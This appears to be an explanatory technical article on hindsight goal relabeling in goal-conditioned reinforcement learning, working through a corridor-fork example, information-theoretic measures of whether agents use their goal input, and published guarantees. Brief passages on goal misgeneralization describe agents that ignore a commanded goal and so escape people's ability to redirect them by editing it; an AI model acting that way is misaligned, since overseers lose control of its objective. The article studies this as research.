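# Hindsight goal relabeling and whether it makes goal-conditioned agents use their goal

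## What hindsight relabeling is, and what it means for an agent to use its goal

Hindsight goal relabeling is a training technique in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It suits agents that are given a new goal at the start of each run, such as a spot on a table to which a robot arm should push a box. An untrained agent misses almost every goal, and a miss earns no reward to learn from. Relabeling replaces the goal in the record of the run with something the agent did reach, so a failed attempt at one target becomes a successful attempt at another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey shot. A player who misses the net to the right learns little about scoring in that net, but the same shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

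Hindsight relabeling is now standard, but it is less clear whether an agent trained this way has to look at its goal at all or can do nearly as well in training by looking only at the scene.

### The basic terms

Suppose a corridor forks into a left arm and a right arm. One arm ends in a door and the other in a blank wall. The door is on the left in half of the layouts and on the right in the other half, and the agent can see from the start which side it is on. Before each run, the agent receives an instruction to go to the left end or the right end. It can follow the instruction whether that end has the door or the wall.

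The state s is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. Here, that is where the agent stands and which side the door is on. An action a is one move (forward, left or right). A trajectory, or episode, is the recorded sequence of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state; it may pick a single action or give each action a probability. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal g as input, and π(a | s, g) is the probability of action a in state s under that goal. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) contrast telling the agent its goal with meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent has to work out its task from experience.

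The collecting policy is whatever produced the recorded behaviour, which may be a script, a person, or an earlier version of the same agent. The commanded goal, which some papers call the desired goal, is the goal the policy was given during the recording. The achieved goal is the outcome the trajectory reached.

Relabeling also requires a way to determine a goal that a given state achieves. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume a function m that takes any state and returns a gole which that state satisfies. A goal may cover only part of the state. In the fork example, m keeps the agent's position and leaves out the door. The reward is 0 for a move that ends at the goal and −1 for any other move. To show how little an agent can learn from such a reward, they use a row of n bits that the agent flips one at a time to match a random target pattern. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion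 patterns, and in practice an ordinary algorithm will never receive any reward except −1.

### Relabeling one failed trajectory

Suppose the door is on the right and the command is "left end". The agent walks to the fork, turns right and carries on to the right end. It has failed, and each of its three moves received a reward of −1.

| Move | Reward under "left end" (commanded) | Reward under "right end" (achieved) |
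|---|---|---|
| Start to fork | −1 | −1 |
| Fork to right arm | −1 | −1 |
| Right arm to right end | −1 | 0 |

To relabel this record, the program picks a state that the agent reached, say the last one, and applies m to it, which gives "right end". It replaces the commanded goal with "right end" in all three moves, then recomputes the rewards, shown in the right-hand column. The states and actions don't change.

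This rewriting is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. A right turn at the fork leads into the right arm whatever the instruction was. However, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that the policy would generally have acted differently under the new goal. This makes the relabeled trajectory "off-policy", meaning that its actions come from a different rule than the one being trained. A method that learns from rewards has to be able to use such data.

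Andrychowicz and colleagues compare several rules for choosing the new goal. The "final" rule gives every move in the episode the goal achieved in the last state, as in the table. The "future" rule gives each move k goals drawn at random from the states that came after it in the same episode. For the turn at the fork, these can only be the right arm or the right end. The "episode" rule draws the k goals from anywhere in the same episode, so the turn may get the start of the corridor as its goal. The agent has already left that place, so the reward stays at −1. The "random" rule draws on every state met so far in training, so it can produce a cross-trajectory goal, which is one taken from another run. For example, a right turn could be stored with "left end" as its goal because an earlier run finished there.

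"Future" did best in their robot-arm tasks, with k at 4 or 8. A k of 4 means four relabeled copies for every original, so four out of five training examples have a new goal. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) also gives 80 percent in its description of the method.

### What the learner does with the new labels

Hindsight experience replay (HER), the method of the 2017 paper, combines relabeling with a learned value function. The function Q(s, a, g) estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s while the goal is g. Each stored move from s to s′ pulls Q(s, a, g) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where r is the reward under g, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Repeated updates carry the effect of the 0 earned at the right end back to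 the turn at the fork. With a short list of possible actions, the agent takes the one with the highest value for its current goal. For continuous movements, such as those of a gripper, a second network learns to propose high-valued actions. HER also keeps a copy of each move with the commanded goal. The right turn is therefore also stored as a move that earned −1 under "left end", so the learner keeps some evidence about what a right turn fails to achieve.

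Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) trains a policy without values or rewards. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) treats each recorded action as an expert's choice for reaching whatever state came h steps later. It builds every example of the form (state s_t, action a_t, goal s_{t+h}, remaining steps h) from each trajectory, then trains the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. The four positions in the corridor yield six examples, two of them about the turn. The agent then samples new commanded goals, runs the updated policy, relabels, imitates everything collected so far, and repeats. Treating the actions as expert choices is justified only if success means being at the goal when time runs out, so that a trajectory that wanders before arriving is as good as a direct one. The argument would fail if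 speed also counted. Unlike HER, GCSL stores only the relabeled examples. If the agent was told to go left but went right, the data omits the original command and records only that it was told to go right and did.

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the world. The learner relabels the recorded trajectories and then either imitates them, as in GCSL, or fits a value function to them, as in HER. The recordings may have no commanded goal, in which case the labels come entirely from hindsight. Ghosh and colleagues mention earlier work, for example, that relabeled recordings of people playing freely with objects. Value learning can also take goals from other trajectories, because it needs only the reward for a move under the new goal, which a program can compute for any goal. Imitation cannot use such goals as easily, because nothing in the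 data shows that the recorded action is a good way to reach them. With either method, the agent cannot try a command and add the result to its data, so any habits of the collecting policy stay in the training set throughout.

### From Kaelbling to HER

The idea is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal changes over time. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* describes an agent that keeps a table DG(s, a, g) of the expected number of steps to goal g after taking action a in state s. The agent chooses actions at random to keep exploring, but is more likely to choose those with smaller entries, which the table rates as better. After moving from s to s′, it shifts DG(s, a, g) toward 1 + min DG(s′, a′, g), one step plus the best estimate from the new state. This update doesn't depend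 on which goal the agent was pursuing, so Kaelbling applied it to every possible goal after every move and called this "all-goals updating". Kaelbling reported that the agent learned changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed.

This approach required a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. According to *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers mostly stayed with problems small enough to list all the goals. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced separate value functions with a single network that takes the goal as an input, and Andrychowicz and colleagues built HER on that work. They do not cite Kaelbling, though Ghosh and colleagues credit her with the first version of relabeling. Matthews and colleagues attribute the later neglect of all-goals updating to the computation it requires, which grows in proportion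 to the number of goals, and they describe HER as the ubiquitous choice when the reward is just success or failure. Their own method revives all-goals updating with a network that outputs values for all goals at once.

HER updates fewer goals per transition than all-goals updating does, and this matters at the fork. When the agent turns right, all-goals updating corrects the estimates for both the left end and the right end. HER's "future" rule relabels that turn only with right-hand goals, so the left end appears as a goal only if it was the original command.

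### When the scene gives the goal away

Now suppose that the collecting policy usually goes to the door. It might be a script that looks for exits, or a person who walks to the door out of habit. In nearly every recording with the door on the right, the agent ends up on the right, so relabeling sets the goal to "right end". Because the door's position now predicts the goal label, a policy that imitates these recordings can choose almost every turn correctly without using the goal input. If that policy is told to go left when the door is on the right, it may well walk to the door.

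The label still carries information that the door lacks, because a few recordings will have gone the other way, and in those only the goal predicts the turn. A learner that fits its data perfectly has to use the goal to get them right. But training rarely fits all the data, and a small dataset may contain no exceptions. Relabeling cannot add such exceptions, because it can label a trajectory only with places where the collecting policy went.

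This matters for oversight because an explicit goal input lets people inspect and change an agent's objective, but only if the agent follows that input. If the agent ignores it, editing the goal doesn't change what the agent does.

In a well-known video-game experiment, a policy learned to follow a regularity in the layout. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In another test, they let the character pass through the end wall, and the agent kept going right through it all 114 times it got there. Placing the coin randomly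 in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go to it wherever it was placed.

The CoinRun agent, however, had no goal input, and nobody relabeled its data. It learned from a correct reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to "move right" when its designers meant "get the coin", and still keep all its skill at jumping over obstacles. It is not evidence that an agent would disregard a command, because this agent never received one. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, come closer to testing whether an agent follows a command, using a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals and not others. Their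 agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no evident reason for the choice. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as a second, unstated goal input.

### Testing whether the goal matters

Success rates are a poor measure of whether an agent uses its goal. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 percent. Most of those coins were on the way. Similarly, at the fork, a policy that only follows doors will score almost perfectly if the test commands point to the door as reliably as the training labels did.

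A better check is to keep the agent in the same state, change only the goal, and see whether its action changes. Goal dependence is how much the action changes. For a policy that outputs probabilities, one measure is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute difference between π(a | s, g) and π(a | s, g′). It is 0 when the two goals produce the same action probabilities and 1 when they produce no action in common. A goal-blind policy scores 0 in every state for every pair of goals.

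The result of this test depends on the state chosen. In the stem of the corridor, both commands call for moving forward, so even an obedient agent will act the same under either one. At the fork, its action should depend strongly on the goal in both layouts. The test compares actions rather than the network's internal values, because a value function can change with the goal and still rank the same action first, which makes the policy goal-blind in practice. A change of action doesn't by itself show obedience, since the agent could respond to "left" by turning right.

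An agent that fails to reach its goal may be ignoring the goal, ignoring the state, or using both but lacking the skill. At the fork, an agent that ignores its goal goes to the door under either command. An agent that ignores the state might push left at every step when told "left", even in the stem, where a wall blocks it. It passes the goal swap, so detecting it requires holding the goal fixed and changing the state. An agent that lacks the skill turns into the correct arm and then gets stuck halfway. More practice might fix that, but more practice on the same recordings, which all head to the door, would give an agent that ignores its goal no new incentive to use it.

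An agent that has lost its skill is often easy to spot. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that when one agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. An agent that ignores its goal can look far more competent. Langosco and colleagues computed, for sample trajectories in a small grid world, the probability that each came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere, and 0.9999 both for a policy that went to the goal's former location and for one that went to its current location.

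## What relabeling does to the link between scene and goal

Relabeling changes which goals are paired with which scenes, so it changes how much an imitator gains in training by reading its goal. The fork is simple enough to calculate this gain exactly, and the figures below come from that calculation, not from a published experiment.

### Where the goal labels come from

Before relabeling, the goal comes before the action. The probability of finding state s, commanded goal g and action a together in the data is

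p(s) · c(g | s) · b(a | s, g)

where p(s) is how often the state comes up, c(g | s) is how often the command in that state is g, and b is the collecting policy. Relabeling throws the command away and fills in the goal last:

p(s) · b(a | s) · f(g | s, a)

Here b(a | s) is how often the collecting policy took action a in state s, averaged over all commands, and f(g | s, a) is how often g was the goal achieved after that action. The share of labels in state s that are g is f(g | s), the sum of b(a | s) · f(g | s, a) over all actions.

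Whoever issues the commands can choose c(g | s) and make it the same in every layout. No one chooses f(g | s) directly, because it depends on what the collecting policy tends to do, how the world responds, and how far ahead in the trajectory the relabeled goals are taken from. If the collecting policy walks to the door 95 percent of the time, 95 percent of the labels in each layout are the door's end of the corridor.

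*Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) compares the relabeled distribution with one in which the goal is chosen first and doesn't depend on the state. It shows that GCSL minimizes the KL divergence between the two, an average log-ratio of probabilities that is zero only when the distributions match. The policy controls only the action probabilities, so training can make those match but leaves the difference in goal probabilities unchanged.

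Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022) raise a related objection in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*. Relabeling pairs each state and action with a goal that the trajectory later reached, which is generally not the goal an optimal policy would have reached from there.

What does the imitator learn from such labels? Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, answer with Bayes' rule. A policy that fits the relabeled data exactly has

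π(a | s, g) = b(a | s) · f(g | s, a) / f(g | s)

A policy trained on relabeled data starts from the collecting policy's average behavior and raises the probability of actions that more often led to the goal g. It ignores its goal in state s if, for each goal, every action taken there led to that goal equally often. This holds whether or not the state predicts the goal.

When the door is on the right and the goal is "left end", the formula gives a left turn at the fork a probability of 0.05 · 1 / 0.05 = 1. A policy that fits the relabeled data exactly therefore turns left as instructed, even though the collecting policy rarely did.

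### What a goal-blind imitator gives up

Imitation learning scores a policy by the probability q it assigns to each recorded action. The loss is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 when q is 100 percent, 1 when q is 50 percent, and 4.3 when q is 5 percent.

A policy that sees only the state has an average loss of H(A | S) plus the average KL divergence from the recorded action frequencies to the policy's own probabilities. The divergence drops to zero when the policy copies the frequencies b(a | s). What remains is H(A | S), the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the recorded action still is to someone who knows the state. No goal-blind policy can do better. The same reasoning gives a minimum of H(A | S, G) for a policy that reads the goal as well. Subtracting one minimum from the other gives

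H(A | S) − H(A | S, G) = I(A; G | S)

This is the conditional mutual information between action and goal given the state, which is the average number of bits of information the goal label adds about the recorded action once the state is known. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the label adds nothing in any state.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for agents that compress the goal into a code Z before choosing an action. It splits the policy's error into modelling error, which better training can remove, and I(A; G | S, Z), the information about the action that the code has lost, which no training of the policy can recover. The proof concerns optimal actions, but the algebra is the same for recorded ones. If Z is constant, the policy is goal-blind and the lost information is I(A; G | S).

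An agent can represent its goal well enough for one purpose but not for another. On a number line where the agent steps left or right, it needs only the distance |s − g| to compute the value of its position. But if its representation keeps only that distance, a goal one step to the left has the same representation as a goal one step to the right, so the policy can't tell which way to step. If the two goals are equally likely, the representation loses one bit of information about the goal.

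Researchers have put I(A; G | S), which measures how much an agent's actions depend on its goal in a given state, to opposite uses. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) write it as the average KL divergence between a policy that reads the goal and a "default" policy that averages over goals. They credit van Dijk and Polani (2011) with first connecting it to the structure of decisions. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, the two policies need to differ only at the junction. Goyal and colleagues penalize this information during training, so that the agent departs from its default only where doing so earns enough reward. In one test, they trained agents on mazes of two rooms and ran them on mazes of ten small rooms. The penalized agent solved nearly all of these and an ordinary goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half, so more goal dependence does not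 always improve performance.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, want the information to be high instead. They train robots to follow spoken-style instructions, and expect a model to attend to an instruction only when it adds something about the action that the camera image doesn't supply. Their example, which is similar to the fork, is a robot that is told to go to a door only when a door is in view. They describe the link between this quantity and instruction-following as a simple conceptual model. That description is fair, because the identity gives the difference between two minimum losses but doesn't guarantee that a network reaches either one.

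### The fork in numbers

In a dataset of 1,000 episodes, half have the door on the left and half have it on the right. The collecting policy turns away from the door with probability e, and relabeling sets each episode's goal to the end the agent reached. At e = 0.05, the episodes with the door on the right contain on average 475 right turns and 25 left turns, and the others contain the reverse. Left and right turns lead to different ends, so the goal determines the turn. H(A | S, G), the entropy of the turn given the scene and the goal, is therefore zero, and the gain from reading the goal equals H(A | S), which is −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

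| Chance of turning away from the door (e) | Episodes that go against the door | Correlation between door side and achieved side | Accuracy of always choosing the door | Gain from reading the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The correlation is the number of episodes that match the door minus the number that don't, divided by the total. At e = 0.05, that is (950 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.9.

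Most of the gain from using the goal comes from 50 of the 1,000 episodes. The best goal-blind policy assigns 95 percent probability to the door side. It loses 4.32 bits on each of the 50 turns to the other side, or 216 bits in all, and 0.07 bits on each of the other 950 turns, or 70 bits in all, for a total of 286 bits. The other two moves in each episode are the same whatever the goal, so the gain averages only about 0.1 bits per recorded move.

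The gain is also a poor measure of how different the two policies are. At e = 0.01, an exact imitator turns left for "left end" and right for "right end" in both layouts. Its goal dependence at the fork is 1, compared with 0 for the goal-blind policy. Yet the two differ by only 0.08 bits in training loss and one percentage point in accuracy, a gap someone could easily miss when looking only at the training curves.

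At e = 0, the data contain no case of "left end" with the door on the right, so any behaviour in that case fits them equally well. Even at e = 0.001, about 37 percent of thousand-episode datasets would contain no exception.

A network still doesn't have to rely on the door. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify (2025)*, which analyses robot policies that take an image and an instruction, uses the chain rule to divide the information available about an action into what the image supplies and what the instruction adds to it. For the fork at e = 0.05, the door supplies 0.71 bits and the goal adds 0.29. If the goal is counted first, it supplies the whole bit and the door adds nothing, so using the goal is the better strategy from the start. But the network may learn to use the door first, perhaps because the door is easier to detect than the goal is to interpret. Learning to use the goal can then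 add only 0.29 bits.

### Three collecting policies, before and after relabeling

At the fork after relabeling, low correlation between the scene and the goal means a strong reason to read the goal, because the turn determines the label there. The table may suggest that correlation with the scene always determines how strong that reason is, but three collecting policies show that it doesn't.

The first agent is always told to go to the door and fails to go there in 5 percent of episodes. The second receives random commands and follows all of them. The third also receives random commands, but it ignores them and heads for the door in 95 percent of episodes.

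| Collecting policy | Correlation of door with command | Gain from reading the command | Correlation of door with achieved goal | Gain from reading the achieved goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sent to the door | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.29 bits |
| Random commands, obedient | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Random commands, stubborn | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.29 bits |

Relabeling changes nothing for the obedient policy, because it always achieves the commanded goal. If that policy took the wrong turn in 5 percent of episodes, the commanded goals would carry 0.71 bits of information about the turn and the achieved goals would carry 1 bit, so relabeling would recover the 0.29 bits lost to those errors.

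The stubborn policy's original labels are uncorrelated with the scene, but an imitator trained on them gains nothing from reading the goal because the commands had no effect on the actions. Relabeling introduces a strong correlation between door and goal, and it also raises the benefit of reading the goal from zero to 0.29 bits.

After relabeling, data from a policy that goes to the door whatever its goal look exactly like data from a policy that was always given the door as its goal, so the relabeled data can't be used to tell which policy was following its goal.

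*LangForce (2026)* partly explains this with a bound: given the image, the information that an instruction shares with the action can't exceed H(G | S), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If the scene fully predicts the goal, as with the commands that always named the door, the instruction adds no information about the action. *APT (2026)* argues that most robot datasets are close to this case, because a trajectory contains many camera frames but only one instruction, and a single frame is usually enough to guess it. *LangForce* concludes that standard imitation can't teach a policy to use the instruction under these conditions. That follows when the scene fully determines the labels, but hindsight labels can avoid the problem to the extent that the collecting policy sometimes does something the scene doesn't predict.

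Under the bound, unpredictable goals make a gain possible but don't guarantee one, because the actions must also depend on the goal. The stubborn policy's commands have the full bit of uncertainty and still give no gain.

For the same reason, scrambling the labels does not solve the problem. Suppose that, at e = 0.05, a random choice between the two ends replaces half of the achieved goals. The correlation between door and label halves, from 0.90 to 0.45, so the dataset may look less biased. But a quarter of the labels no longer match the turn, so the gain from reading the label falls from 0.29 bits to about 0.04, and an imitator has less reason to use the goal.

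Adding different actions in the same scene does work. Glossop and colleagues use a vision-language model to propose other instructions the robot could have followed at points in a recording, and a simpler policy to generate the matching movements. They show that the information between instruction and action is at least H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o), where o is the image, ℓ is the instruction, and ℓᵃ is a basic command such as "turn left". The bound is high when each image comes with varied basic commands and each instruction clearly indicates one of them. At the fork, adding one synthetic opposite turn for every recorded turn would make left and right equally common in both layouts, and the gain would rise from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The synthetic movements must be good enough to imitate, which is easier to achieve for a single turn than for a long task.

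### Near goals and far goals

So far the label has always been the end of the corridor. A relabeling rule can also use a state one step or a hundred steps ahead, and the distance may change how much information the label gives about the current action.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove that it can't reveal more as the distance grows, provided that the collecting policy acts on the current state alone. Such a policy is Markovian, meaning that once the current state is known, the past makes no further difference. Let A be the action now, X the state k steps later, and Y a state later still. By the chain rule, the information that X and Y together carry about A, given the present state S, splits in two ways:

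I(A; X | S) + I(A; Y | S, X) = I(A; Y | S) + I(A; X | S, Y)

The second term on the left is zero, because whatever happens after X depends only on X. Rearranging gives

I(A; X | S) − I(A; Y | S) = I(A; X | S, Y)

and the right-hand side can't be negative. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which no later step in a chain can restore information that an earlier step has lost.

The information need not fall, though. At the fork, the arm and the end of the arm reveal the turn equally well. The information falls when paths that began with different actions merge. Suppose both arms lead to the same hall. At e = 0.05, the label "left arm" or "right arm" still gives 0.29 bits of information about the turn at the fork, but the label "hall" gives none because every path gets there. An exact imitator would obey a command to enter the left arm. If told to go to the hall, it would take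 the door side 95 percent of the time, which is fine because both arms lead there.

Zhou and colleagues describe two common ways for paths to merge. An agent may make a mistake and correct it, leaving no trace in the final state. Or a task's steps may work in more than one order. For example, an arm can put three cubes in their places in six orders, and the finished arrangement is the same each time.

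Most relabeling rules choose goals at a mix of distances. When the distance is random, the information in the label is at most the average of the information at each distance. A rule that labels the turn with the arm half the time and the hall the other half gives about 0.14 bits. Choosing distant goals more often lowers the upper limit, but doesn't necessarily lower the information itself at every step.

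The result also requires the goal to be a complete state, as it is in *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks. In hindsight experience replay, the goal often covers only part of the state, such as a position, and then the information can grow with distance. For example, a lever near the start might open either the left or the right arm of a maze. One step after the agent pulls it, the agent's position carries no information about which arm opened, but ten steps later it may be enough to identify the arm with certainty.

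### Collecting policies with hidden intentions

People and goal-directed programs rarely act on the current state alone. They also have an intention that lasts through the episode, so a distant outcome can be more informative than a nearer one.

Suppose the stem of the corridor has two lanes that merge at a narrow gate just before the fork. A person decides at the start, with equal probability, to go left or right, takes the lane on that side, goes through the gate and makes the matching turn. One step after the first choice, the person's position gives one bit of information about that choice, because it shows which lane they took. At the gate, everyone is in the same position, so it gives none. In the left or right arm, the position gives one bit again, because the same intention determined both the lane and the turn. The term that vanished in the proof, I(A; Y | S, X), is now one bit.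 With a Markovian policy, the turn after the gate couldn't depend on the lane, so the information would stay at zero.

The agents that generate data for relabeling usually have a commanded goal. Relabeling removes that command from the record, which makes it a hidden intention. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues model this situation in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024). In their model, each trajectory comes from a policy with a context h, such as a goal, an instruction or the user's identity, and the dataset doesn't store h.

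A classical result shows that for any such mixture of policies, there is a single Markovian policy that visits each state as often overall as the mixture does. Eysenbach and colleagues use this result to treat the pooled data as coming from one policy. But Ghugare and colleagues show that the futures that follow a given state can still differ between the recordings and that policy, so much that some state-goal pairs the policy would produce never occur together in the recordings. The formula for the imitator and the identity for its loss still hold as long as f(g | s, a) describes the futures actually in the data, but the rule that information can't grow with distance no longer holds.

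Benchmark datasets differ in this respect. According to *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, the "navigate" maze data in OGBench come from a noisy expert that repeatedly heads for randomly chosen points. A point far along the expert's route may therefore be a good indicator of its present direction. The "play" robot-arm data come from non-Markovian scripts whose random errors persist over time, while the "noisy" robot-arm data come from Markovian scripts with independent errors. Of these three datasets, only "noisy" fits the proof's assumption about the collecting policy.

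### Tests of training distance

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training on distant goals changes how a policy behaves when given near ones. Ordinary success rates can't isolate this effect, because distant goals are harder to reach anyway. The researchers therefore kept the tasks fixed, varied only the goals used in training, and gave each trained policy a series of nearby waypoints from a planner that knew the optimal route. The main results are averages over four simulated robot-arm tasks, with three training runs for each setting.

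Policies trained by plain imitation got much worse at reaching nearby waypoints as their training goals moved further away. Policies that used a learned value function declined less, and how much less depended on the training method. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some training goals with unrelated states from the dataset, every method did worse. Distance alone didn't account for all the results, since a training mix that included distant goals but favoured near ones could still do well.

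The researchers tested whether the policies were responding less to the goal by measuring how much the chosen action changed when they slightly altered the goal or the state. The goal's share of this sensitivity fell as the training distance grew, even for nearby goals. The loss for nearby goals is a defect, but some loss for far goals is reasonable because, as the researchers point out, shifting where a cube should end up needn't affect how the arm first reaches for it.

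The inequality alone doesn't predict that defect. An exact imitator would learn from near-goal examples that near goals matter, whatever it learned from far-goal ones. But a network uses the same weights for both, so learning to rely on the state for far goals could make it do the same for near ones. The defect could also arise because training on more distant goals gives the policy fewer near ones to practise on. The experiments don't fully separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues also list their cube and scene tasks with "play" data, which don't meet the Markovian condition of their proof. They note that their sensitivity measure is local and doesn't estimate I(A; G | S).

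Their attempt to fix the problem is better evidence that sensitivity matters. They started with a method that trains a policy for distant goals to copy the actions of a policy trained only on near goals. They added a training term that makes the distant-goal policy also copy how strongly the near-goal policy's actions respond to changes in the state. On OGBench, success rose from 40 to 57 percent with two cubes and from 4 to 30 percent with three, but only from 0 to 3 percent with four. The policy also became more sensitive to its goal, although the added term compared only responses to the state.

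On a simpler test, moving one cube while two others were present, success rose from 18 to 74 percent. Just penalizing sensitivity to the state gave 24 percent at best. So the policy had to learn which parts of the scene to respond to, rather than just become less sensitive to all of it, and the near-goal policy provided that information.

Value learning holds up better because the values give it a second source of information about the goal. Zhou and colleagues analyse a method that starts from the relabeled imitator and raises the probability of actions with high values. They show that its average squared distance from the goal-blind policy is at most

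E[Δ²] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

where Δ is the difference in value between the best and worst recorded actions for a given state and goal, and α sets how weakly the method responds to values. If both terms are small, the policy has to be nearly goal-blind. The reverse doesn't follow, since this is only an upper limit.

The value term also shrinks with distance. On the number line of Hyeon and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, when the goal is 10 steps away, a step toward it is worth 1.80 more than a step in the other direction. The difference falls to 0.73 at 100 steps and 0.013 at 500. The right direction is just as clear at 500 steps as at 10, but at 500 a small error in the learned values is enough to hide it.

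## What the guarantees for relabeled imitation cover

At the fork, a policy that exactly imitates the relabeled data follows its goal even if the policy that collected the data nearly always went to the door. Researchers have proved more general results about such imitators, but most concern success rate, which can sometimes be high even when a policy doesn't use its goal.

### GCSL's lower bound

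GCSL is meant to maximize J(π), the probability that the agent is at its commanded goal when time runs out. What it trains on is J_GCSL(π), the expected sum of the log-probabilities that π gives to the recorded actions when it receives the achieved goal as input. Ghosh and colleagues connect the two by proving that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

where T is the length of an episode and C doesn't depend on π. The term α is the largest difference between π and the collecting policy over all states, goals and remaining times, on the same 0-to-1 scale as goal dependence. The proof assumes that a single policy collected the data and that every label is the final state of its trajectory.

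The α² term comes from the standard result that data from an old policy is a reliable guide to a new one only while the two are similar. This result gives a lower bound that counts only the trajectories that reached their commanded goal. Ghosh and colleagues then add the failed trajectories under their new labels. Log-probabilities are never positive, so this cannot raise the total, and it is still a lower bound. The added looseness disappears if no trajectories failed, or if the failed ones had the same distribution as the successful ones.

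The bound holds for every policy, including goal-blind ones, and it can be higher for a goal-blind policy than for one that follows its goal. The stubborn collecting policy from the previous section gets random commands and goes to the door 95 percent of the time regardless. A goal-blind copy of it has α = 0 and loses about 0.2 per episode in natural-log units. The exact imitator loses nothing, but when it is told "left end" with the door on the right, it always turns left, while the collecting policy did so 5 percent of the time. Its α is therefore 0.95, and with three moves the penalty is 24 × 0.95², or about 21.7. This makes the bound about 21 higher for the goal-blind copy, although the quantity being bounded can only lie between 0 and 1. The copy would reach the commanded end half the time and the exact imitator every time.

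A second theorem by Ghosh and colleagues does imply goal use, for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same effect. If the collecting policy gives every action some probability, and π is within ε of the exact imitator for every state, goal and remaining time, then the success rate of π is less than εT below the best possible. An action that once led to the goal in h steps can do so again, so an exact imitator conditioned on the remaining time only picks actions from which the goal can still be reached in that time. When two goals need different actions, its choice must therefore depend on the goal.

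The theorem's condition on ε concerns the worst case, but training minimizes an average. At e = 0.01, the goal-blind policy is only 0.08 bits per episode from the minimum loss, but in the rare case that matters it is 0.99 away from the exact imitator. The theorem then allows a shortfall of nearly 3, so it guarantees nothing. A finite dataset may also miss some combinations of state and goal entirely. For those, the proof defines the exact imitator as choosing at random, but nothing in training makes a network do the same. The main version of GCSL that Ghosh and colleagues ran doesn't receive the remaining time as an input, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

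The theorem also does not apply when speed matters, as it does for Zhang and Stadie, who note that relabeled actions are often suboptimal for goals more than one step away. In their experiments, Q-learning on relabeled data did better than imitation, and adding an unrestricted imitation term to Q-learning made it worse. The term helped only when they restricted it to actions that, according to the learned values, brought the agent closer to the goal.

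### Averaging and reweighting

Eysenbach and colleagues analyse imitators that have no clock, in tasks where the agent earns more by reaching its goal sooner. They show that f(g | s, a), with later arrivals counting for less, equals the Q-value of action a under the collecting policy for the task of reaching g. An imitator of relabeled data is therefore making a kind of value-based update without ever learning a value function. They split this update, the Bayes' rule formula from the previous section, into two steps:

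averaging: b(a | s) = sum over g of c(g | s) · b(a | s, g)

reweighting: π(a | s, g) ∝ b(a | s) · Q(s, a, g)

Reweighting never lowers the return below that of the pooled policy b(a | s). But the agent that collected the data followed b(a | s, g), which may have been much better than the pooled policy, and the reweighted policy can do worse than b(a | s, g).

A worked example has one state, a continuous range of actions and two equally common tasks. Averaging mixes the two task policies, and reweighting only partly separates them. The final policies earn about 13 percent less than the ones that collected the data. Since the calculation is exact, neither a larger network nor more data would help.

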